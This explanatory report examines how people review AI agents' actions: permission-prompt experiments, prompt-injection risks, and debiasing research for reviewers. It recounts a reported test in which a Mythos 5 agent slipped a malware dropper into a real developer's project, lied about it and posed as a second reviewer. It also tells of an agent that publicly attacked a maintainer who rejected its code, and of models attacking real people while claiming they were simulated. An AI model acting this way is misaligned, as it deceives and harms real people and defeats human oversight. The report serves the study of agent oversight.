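That does not work if the attacker wants something the user has already allowed. Suppose the administrator has given the agent permission to rewrite the backup script. That permission would cover both a change needed for the repair and a change prompted by instructions on a web page. To tell them apart, the administrator would have to read the change or find out what the agent had read.

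### Agents with a goal of their own

A misaligned agent is the hardest of the four for a reviewer to recognise, since it may stray from the task only at a late step. Anthropic describes two kinds of evidence that could expose it, its actions and its private reasoning. A reviewer can stop an action that breaks a rule even if the agent conceals its reasoning, and the reasoning may reveal the agent's intent even if its actions look harmless. A person answering a permission prompt usually sees only the action.

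In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. An incident that summer made the boundary between overeagerness and misalignment less clear.

### The agent that lied to a software maintainer

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced AI models, gave agents the security challenge of finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

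In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent came across a real developer whose email domain it had already seen in the test environment. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent wrongly concluded that the developer's software would give it control of a target in the challenge. It hid a malware dropper (code that installs malicious software) in a change it submitted to one of the developer's projects, a network scanner called myNetwork. The change looked like an ordinary bug fix, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

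Whether the stated-task presumption held depends on the reviewer. AISI, which set the task, says the agent acted to complete it, so an AISI reviewer who assumed the change was meant to help solve the challenge would have been correct. The developer who maintained myNetwork did not know about the challenge and had only the agent's false description of the change.

AISI credits the maintainer with catching and refusing the code, but the public warning came from Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to. He posted on the project's page that the change contained a hidden malware dropper, according to a Reuters interview with him carried by Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade magazine. The interview does not cover what first made him look closely at the code.

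The agent denied the accusation and created a second account to pose as an engineer in Germany who had reviewed the code and found it clean. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, and concluded that he had been right. The maintainer then rejected the change "for security reasons" and confirmed that it contained a dropper. It is unknown whether the maintainer would have rejected it without the warning.

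Demir ran the change instead of continuing to argue about its purpose, which gave him evidence that did not come from the person proposing it. This was a discriminating check, a test whose result would differ depending on whether the change served its stated purpose or another plan. A crash fix would not have installed anything. One agent controlled both accounts that contradicted him, so although they looked independent, the second account's support added no evidence.

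Such a check can be risky without isolation. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment of an outsider who tested its malicious code.

On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's own security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff then examined the agent's activity and found the malicious change within minutes or hours. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. No monitoring compared the agent's steps with the limits of its task as it worked, and AISI admits that a purpose-built system could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

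A refusal does not always stop an agent. In another case Anthropic describes, a maintainer of the charting library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

### Overeager or misaligned

AISI's explanation of the myNetwork attack fits Anthropic's definition of overeager behaviour better than its definition of misalignment, because the agent was pursuing the goal that AISI had set. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of persistence on a hard task. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed.

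In its October follow-up, AISI (2026) defines alignment more broadly, as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. By that definition, the attack was an alignment failure, whatever goal it served. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs in which the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the behaviour amounted to severe overreach and dishonesty.

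Other companies' models have behaved similarly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's model attempted such attacks more often than its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The tests were entirely simulated and again ran without the filters against cyber misuse.

For a maintainer deciding on a change, whether the agent's explanation can be trusted matters more than whether the agent was overeager or misaligned. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt such explanations. The researchers recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often argued, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers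 found similar results with models from other companies.

A reviewer might therefore learn more by asking an agent which people its action would affect than by asking it to justify the action. The researchers did not test this with human reviewers, and an agent that lies to a maintainer about its code could also lie about whom its action affects.

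## What experiments show about people reviewing AI agents

Several experiments, nearly all from 2026, tested people who were overseeing an AI agent or checking its work, so they are more direct evidence than studies of auditors or of people watching animated dots. Participants missed many, and sometimes nearly all, of the problems that researchers had planted, but it is less clear why.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

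In the largest experiment, which Anthropic cited in August 2026 for its switch to automated review, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

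The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer let through. If they had served as a second check after it and behaved the same way, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

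People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous prompt's position in the session was random. If it was not, the lower rate may partly reflect a different mix of people later in the session, since those who click quickly get through more prompts.

Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many of them click through by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how much attention users pay. The rate is more informative when compared with the experiment, in which testers late in a session refused a clearly dangerous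 command about 5% of the time, hardly more often than ordinary users refuse prompts of any kind. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people doing different work.

The 39% of plans that users reject is also hard to interpret. Anthropic takes it as a sign of closer scrutiny, which may be right, but users can also reject a plan because they would prefer the work done differently. Such preferences matter much less when an agent asks to run a test.

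Many users have stopped reviewing most commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

The experiment's artificial setting could have pushed the result in either direction. Testers may have been careless because they had nothing of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the result. Its announcement does not describe the dangerous commands or give a false-alarm rate for either kind of reviewer. An automated reviewer that blocked almost everything would also catch 89% of dangerous commands, so the catch rate alone can't show which reviewer is better.

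Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions where people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action of production-level severity that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions.

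### Programmers who checked and still missed the defect

The testers in Anthropic's experiment may barely have looked at the command. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people who did look. Their 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automated checks fail in two others, and had a defect that the checks did not catch in the remaining two. The researchers had told all the participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

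In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. A discriminating check would be to test one charge with an equal refund, because the total should be zero and the faulty code would return the full charge.

The study produced usable results for 71 tasks with a hidden defect, and participants fixed 28 of them, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

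| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, bringing the total to 28. The largest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, people made a general check, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five others, they tested for a sensible risk, but the wrong one. In five, they saw output that revealed the defect but did not realise what it meant.

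Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 on the others. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness also helped, but only when compared with their usual rating. Sixteen people caught one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they caught it.

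After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done, and then gave them three more. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, while their confidence hardly changed. They made extra checks in about 92% of tasks in both rounds, but in the second their checks were more often relevant and they were better at recognising what the results meant. One participant recalled suspecting "a trap in the questions" after seeing the first results, so the gain may come from learning that defects existed, from practice, or from both.

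A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did about equally well on hidden defects before and after the visible failure (39% and 40%), so any benefit depended on how soon the defect followed.

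The tasks differed greatly in difficulty. Nine of 12 participants fixed the billing defect, but only one of 12 fixed an error that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. With different defects, the figure could have been much higher or lower than 39%.

### Accepting an answer because the steps look reasonable

Some agents show their users a trace, a record of the steps they took and why. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether traces help people find mistakes. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser.

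In the first study, participants ran the agent on several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

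The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a text with links to the evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants had to decide whether a finished answer was correct. They recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

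Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process seemed reasonable. One explained, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Reviewers can tell that a step is sensible by imagining themselves in the agent's place, one of the methods Csibra and Gergely described, but the errors were often in how the agent carried out the step.

For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the trace, with ticks beside the requirements that the agent had met. An assumption might be that a family buying museum membership did not want to bring guests. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The published percentages and averages imply these counts:

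| | Ordinary trace | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average time taken to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

People found errors faster with the new display, but they didn't find more errors. Accuracy rose slightly, entirely because there were two fewer false alarms. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident about it with the new display, but the sample was so small that the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

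The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers had filled in the list from the agent's own record, so the ticks showed the agent's assessment of its work, including any requirements it had wrongly recorded as met.

### Four reasons for the same click

A reviewer may approve a harmful request because they did not read it, did not understand it, lacked a fact needed to judge it, or understood it and assumed that it served the task. Only the last of these is the stated-task presumption, and researchers cannot distinguish it from the others if they record only approvals.

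Inattention probably explains much of Anthropic's result, because a clearly dangerous command is hard to interpret charitably and the decline over a session looks like fatigue. But the decline could also have occurred partly because testers who had seen fifty harmless requests became readier to assume that the next one was part of the job.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, also blame inattention. They studied 303 people working with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one scenario, a hidden note in a résumé led the agent to favour a particular job candidate. With only a warning at the start, 8.6% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed, or might have noticed, anything unusual. Only 24% had noticed the warning. Li and colleagues describe participants as so absorbed in finishing the task that they had no attention left for threats. But people absorbed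 in a task may also interpret everything they see in terms of it, so the finding also fits the presumption that an agent's actions serve its task. Inattention also can't fully explain the hidden-defect study, where people made extra checks in 65 of 71 tasks.

The evidence on whether technical skill helps reviewers is mixed. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In Li and colleagues' study, people with technical expertise noticed something wrong slightly less often than others did (6.8% of the time compared with 9.6%). Knowing Python helps a person find a bug in Python, but it may not help them notice that somebody has tampered with the agent.

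Reviewers also miss problems that they aren't shown. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, but nothing in the request shows that the agent copied raw invoice data into the file several steps earlier.

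Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about harmful requests. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the harmful requests. Those who also saw the exact parameters, the user's original restriction and a full log approved 32.5%. Approval of harmless requests fell only from 91.7% to 87.5%. Missing information seems to explain many of the mistaken approvals, but volunteers who had all the relevant facts on the screen still approved about a third of the harmful requests.

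Users have the same trouble outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports and finds that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code the script contains run.

The clearest signs of charitable reading are the explanations that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues collected, in which people said they accepted a wrong answer because the steps made sense. But people cannot always report accurately why they decided something, and these participants were judging whether an answer was correct. Neither they nor the participants in the hidden-defect study had been given a reason to wonder what else the agent might be trying to do. Both studies are therefore more relevant to trust in an agent's competence than to assumptions about its purpose.

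*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) addresses the question of purpose more directly. Participants with no software background supervised an agent through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond them. In one group, 34 people approved or refused each action.

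| Action beyond the task | Approved by |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 12 of 34 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 11 of 34 |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 of 34 |

Almost everyone allowed the call, the action that looks most like part of the trip. This fits the presumption that an agent's actions serve its task, but the call is also free and nearly harmless, which could explain the result equally well. About two thirds of participants refused to pay for insurance and a lounge pass, though these also suit a trip.

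Yan's results also count against a strong version of the presumption, in which reviewers assume that whatever the agent proposes must serve the task. The group approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the others. These reviewers had some advantages over the administrator. They saw only 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain language. Most people also have a view on whether a stranger should read their messages, while few have one on whether a backup script needs a particular file.

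### Keeping the request and changing the task

An experiment could separate these explanations by showing all reviewers the same request, but telling some that the agent was repairing the backups and others that it was formatting the staff newsletter. Reviewers who do not read the request should approve it equally often in both groups.

A difference between the groups would not by itself show a mistake, because a repair really does make a request for the storage password more reasonable. The request would need to be equally harmful whichever task the agent had. It might read the password and also send it to an unfamiliar address, with nothing in either task to justify sending it. If reviewers approved this more often during the repair, the task would be making a harmful action look acceptable. Asking them afterwards what the command did, and what they thought it was for, would help to identify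 the other causes:

| Cause of the miss | What the reviewer says afterwards | Effect of a task that fits the request |
|---|---|---|
| Did not read it | Cannot recall the file or the address | None |
| Did not understand it | Recalls the command but not what it does | Probably small |
| Lacked a fact | Explains the command but does not know, say, who owns the address | Small once the prompt supplies the fact |
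| Stated-task presumption | Explains the command and gives a reason connected with the task | More approvals |

Searches of recent preprints found no experiment testing how human reviewers come to assume that an agent's actions serve its task, though one may exist elsewhere. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that the same permission could be acceptable or unacceptable depending on its scope, the task and the environment. This suggests that the task matters to them, but they were describing what they believe they do. A user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) included unnecessary data in a quarter of its permission questions. The study varied what the agent asked for, but not the purpose of its work.

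*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested four AI models that operate a phone on a user's behalf. Partway through a task, the Calendar app showed a pop-up asking for access to the user's contacts to share playlists. The pop-up was the same whether the model was using a music player or working in the calendar.

| Model | Allowed it during a music task | Allowed it during a calendar task |
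|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 0 of 10 | 9 of 14 |
| Gemini | 6 of 9 | 14 of 14 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 12 | 7 of 14 |
| Qwen | 0 of 10 | 13 of 14 |

Overall, the models allowed the request in 15% of music tasks and 77% of calendar tasks, although sharing playlists has no evident use in a calendar. A second pop-up, shown during music tasks and tasks in the Contacts app, gave a similar result.

The models may have been responding to something simpler than a request's purpose. In the calendar task, the app making the request was also the app in use, so a model that approved any request from the current app would produce the same figures. The models were also approving requests that blocked their own work, whereas a human reviewer judges someone else's work. Whether people would behave similarly is unknown, but this would not be hard to test. Yan's simulated day could include the same call to the airport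 for a user who has no flight to catch.

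## Whether people can be taught to consider alternative explanations

If the administrator approves the password request because the repair is the only explanation that comes to mind, the obvious remedy is to get them to consider others. A company could tell reviewers to do so at the moment they decide, give them a procedure for comparing explanations, or train them beforehand. Researchers have tested each approach on students, programmers, auditors or intelligence analysts, none of whom were approving an AI agent's actions. Some tests had good results, but in others, people who searched for alternatives became more attached to the explanation they already had.

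### Asking for a second explanation

Explaining how an event could happen tends to make it seem more likely, much as Koonce's auditors became more sure of a cause after arguing for it. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an experiment by Ross and colleagues (1977) on this effect. Participants read psychiatric patients' case histories and wrote down why a patient might later have done something, such as contributing to the Peace Corps. Afterwards they thought the event more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical.

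A well-known remedy comes from Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), who argued in *Considering the opposite* that several biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran two experiments with 150 participants. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) summarise the results in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*. People who imagined how they would have responded if a piece of evidence had pointed the other way were less inclined to dismiss evidence that conflicted with their views. People who saw conflicting evidence before looking for information searched less for support for their views.

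For a reviewer, the opposite is not obvious, because "this request does not serve the repair" describes no plan that they could picture. Hirt and Markman tested whether considering any other plausible explanation would be enough. Their 307 students each spent eight minutes on the files of two firefighters, one successful and one not. The files included a test of whether each firefighter preferred risky or cautious actions. Both had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the files showed no link between risk-taking and success.

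Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, why they might make worse ones, or why risk-taking might make no difference. Others explained two of these possibilities in turn, and a control group explained none. Immediately afterwards, all the students gave their own view on a 13-point scale, where 7 meant no relationship and higher numbers meant risk-takers did better.

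| What the students explained | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 |
| Why risk-takers might do worse | 5.9 |
| Why it might make no difference | 8.1 |
| Why risk-takers might do better | 10.1 |
| Any two of these | 8.2 to 8.9, depending on the pair |

A second explanation removed the effect of the first, even when it was not the opposite one. Students who had explained two relationships were also as likely to mention the third when they justified their ratings. This suggests that thinking of one alternative can make others easier to see. An administrator who had thought of theft might then wonder whether the agent was collecting passwords for another system.

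But the second explanation only returned students to the view of those who had explained nothing. That view did not match the files either. Both groups estimated a clear positive correlation of about 0.3, perhaps because of what they already believed about firefighters. Thinking of theft might similarly undo the first explanation's effect on the administrator without correcting any mistaken beliefs they already had about agents.

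A later study in the same paper found that the effect depended on how plausible the alternative seemed to people. An administrator who has never heard of prompt injection may think it far-fetched that a coding tool would steal backups, and dismiss the idea immediately.

Arguing against a supplied answer can help experts too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer gave experts a figure and found that the figure influenced their estimates less if they first listed arguments against it. The same exercise might have helped the senior auditors who saw a company's profit before making their own estimate.

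### Telling reviewers what to look for

An instruction can also name the kind of problem to look for. In an online experiment for *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them professional software engineers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code contained two security flaws. When a database error occurred, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

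The researchers randomly divided the reviewers into four groups. One received no special instructions. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a security flaw. Two of these three groups also had to work through a checklist, and both checklists had items that covered the two flaws. The reviewers began as soon as they had read the instructions.

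| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

In the study by Braz and colleagues, the instruction raised the share of reviewers who found at least one flaw from 24% to 72%, a large effect for a few sentences of text. The paper says the instruction made reviewers eight times as likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The share of reviewers was about three times as high.

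Reviewers who had not been instructed often said they missed the logged password because they were concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code. Some had made charitable assumptions. One supposed there would be a separate security assessment. Even a reviewer who had been looking for security flaws accepted the weak protection, expecting that it "could be configured in another part of the software". These reviewers resemble an administrator who imagines an unusual backup script to make sense of an odd request.

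The instruction helped less where reviewers lacked knowledge. Most of those who looked for security problems but still missed the weak protection said they did not know enough, and a checklist item about weak methods is of little use to someone who believes MD5 is strong. Some reviewers read the checklist only after finishing the review, or ignored it. In Ballou's experiment, the one-page reminder of other causes helped, but not when the auditors also had to write review notes.

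Braz and colleagues do not report how often reviewers flagged harmless code, so some of the gain may have come from a general increase in suspicion. This matters when harmful actions are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that an instruction raised the share of harmful requests that reviewers stopped from 24% to 72%, and the share of harmless requests that they refused from 2% to 5%. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, reviewers would refuse about 62 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one they stopped. If each of those refusals caused a delay costing $50, stopping one more harmful request would cost about $3,100. The instruction would save the company money only if a harmful request would have cost it more than that.

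The instruction also named a type of harm, so it did not test whether reviewers can think of one themselves. A company that wants its administrators to notice stolen passwords may do better to mention stolen passwords than to tell them to keep an open mind. But they could then overlook a danger the company had not thought to mention.

### Following a procedure

Intelligence agencies face a similar problem, because an analyst who settles on one account of events may interpret all later reports to fit it. The US and British governments both recommend a procedure called the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then removes evidence that doesn't help to distinguish between the explanations, and favours the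 one with the least evidence against it, ignoring the evidence for each.

An administrator who applied this procedure to the password request would correctly cross it out as uninformative, because it is consistent with both repair and theft. Neither purpose would then have any evidence against it, so the table would show a tie. Theft is far rarer than repair, but the procedure has no step for taking that into account.

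Dhami and colleagues tested the procedure on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day course in the procedure and had to use it on the test, while the others could use any method. Dhami and colleagues do not report how long after the course this group took the test. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, and which of the characteristics the man had. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46%, and the next most likely had 31%.

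| | Used the procedure | Used their own method |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Considered how well the evidence distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The course changed how the analysts worked but did not make them noticeably more accurate. Both groups did only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The trained analysts paid more attention to which evidence was informative, as intended. But they mostly ignored the population shares, and about a third reached a conclusion that did not follow from their own table.

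Only five of the 25 analysts relied solely on evidence against each tribe, as the procedure's designers intended. Most of the others counted the evidence both for and against each tribe, which makes better use of the information. The experiment is therefore a better test of what happens when an organisation teaches the procedure than of the procedure itself.

The experiment also could not show whether the procedure helps people think of a missing possibility, which is the step that matters most to a reviewer. The instructions named all four tribes, and nearly everyone in both groups listed them. An administrator who drew up the table with only "expired password" and "changed password" across the top could complete every step and never consider theft.

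Earlier tests were smaller and gave mixed results. Dhami and colleagues describe one by Lehner and colleagues (2008) with 24 participants. The procedure reduced confirmation bias among participants without experience of analysis but not among those with it, who had shown less bias to begin with.

### Training meant to last

Instructions and procedures both depend on a reminder to use them. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether training works without one. Graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school, played a computer game for 80 to 100 minutes. In the game, they were amateur detectives looking for a missing neighbour, and they made decisions that tended to bring out confirmation bias. The game then explained the bias, gave each player feedback on how much they had shown, and set practice problems.

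One type of problem in the game teaches players to make what amounts to a discriminating check. Suppose a cake turns out well with margarine, honey and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients, and the player wants to know whether the honey was responsible. The useful test is to bake it again with sugar instead of honey and change nothing else.

The students also solved a business case in one of their regular classes, and nobody told them it was connected with the game. Each acted as the head of a motor racing team and decided whether to race despite a risk of engine failure. The researchers based the case on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The story and the possible winnings favoured racing. Only students who compared two graphs, one of races with engine failures and one of races without, could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

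Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% made the wrong choice and raced, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not. This is a relative reduction of 19%, although the paper's abstract gives 29%. On average, the trained students had played the game 18 days earlier.

The evidence that the training's effect lasted is weaker than that average suggests. Most of the trained students had played the game no more than 11 days before the case. The other 57 had played it 43 to 52 days before, and 63.2% of them raced. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between the recent players and the earlier ones. But the earlier players raced only nine percentage points less often than the untrained students, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size.

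The students chose their own training sessions, so their assignment to the two groups was not random. Those who had trained before the case also scored higher on a short test of whether people question their first answer. The training effect remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences. It also held among the 94 students who had played within three days before or after the case. In that group, 48.0% of trained students raced, compared with 72.7% of untrained ones. These checks make it less likely that the effect arose because better decision-makers signed up earlier.

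When justifying their choices in writing, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07) but not significantly more against it (1.23 compared with 1.08). The game may have made them less eager to support the favoured option without making them much better at thinking of objections. They wrote these arguments after choosing, so they may not have decided for the reasons they gave.

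The only right answer in the case was the cautious one, not to race. A course that made students refuse every risk would have produced the same improvement, and the study had no second case in which racing was correct. Sellier and colleagues checked for greater caution by measuring students' confidence. Trained students were less confident, but this did not account for their choices.

### When the search for alternatives backfires

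A conscientious reviewer might try to think of every other purpose a request could serve. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that a long search for alternatives can have the opposite of its intended effect. The study was about hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as inevitable once one knows it. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and most also learned who had won. Some then listed ways the war could have ended differently.

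In the second of two experiments, 79 students made their lists and then immediately estimated how likely they would have considered the reported outcome if they had not known it.

| What the students had done | Average probability of the reported outcome |
|---|---|
| Did not learn the outcome | 48% |
| Learned it, listed nothing | 58% |
| Learned it, listed 2 alternatives | 54% |
| Learned it, tried to list 10 alternatives | 68% |

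Students who tried to list ten alternatives thought of nearly nine on average, yet they were the most convinced that the war had to end as it did. They also found the task harder than those who listed two did. Sanna and colleagues conclude that students took the difficulty as a sign that the war could have ended in few other ways. The first experiment, with 56 students, gave a similar result.

Two other papers by the same researchers provide more evidence for this explanation. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, people who tensed their brow muscles while considering alternatives also became more convinced of the known outcome. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed either four or 12 ways in which a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 increased the bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty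 to their own lack of knowledge. Their judgments tended toward less bias.

Professionals who check other people's explanations can be less skeptical when they come up with more alternatives. Thibodeau, Rose and colleagues (2019), in *Analytical Procedures*, asked 92 senior auditors from two of the four largest accounting firms to think of plausible ways a company's figures might be wrong. Those who produced more of them found the task harder, relied more on the client's own explanation, and rated the risk of fraud lower.

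This is the most worrying result for a company that wants its reviewers to think harder. The auditors were experienced, and their job was to be sceptical. They came up with the kind of harmful alternatives a reviewer needs to consider, but still became more inclined to believe the explanation they were supposed to test. Similarly, an administrator who struggled to think of a fifth way to misuse the storage password could become surer that the agent was only repairing the backups.

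This may be compatible with Heiman's finding that auditors who thought of no more than two alternatives became more confident in the client's explanation, although the two results seem to conflict. In both cases, the auditors may have treated their own search as evidence, since struggling to produce a long list can make people doubt the alternatives as much as finding only a few. But how easily the administrator can imagine a theft depends largely on how many attacks they have read about, and has little to do with this particular agent.

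### How many alternatives to ask for

These results favour asking a reviewer for one alternative, or two at most. In Hirt and Markman's experiment, a single further explanation cancelled the first. In the hindsight experiments, asking for two alternatives did no harm, but asking for ten or 12 did. None of these studies shows where between two and ten the harm begins. It probably varies, since a security specialist could list five ways to misuse a password more easily than most administrators could list two.

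The benefit of considering only one or two alternatives is less certain. Students who listed two other endings to the war gave an average between those of students who did not know the outcome and students who knew it but listed nothing. The average did not differ significantly from either, but with about 20 students in each group, a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. Hirt and Markman's students also wrote a full explanation, whereas the students in the hindsight study only had to note brief thoughts. A reviewer may therefore gain more from working out one alternative fully, including what the agent would do next with the password, than from briefly naming two.

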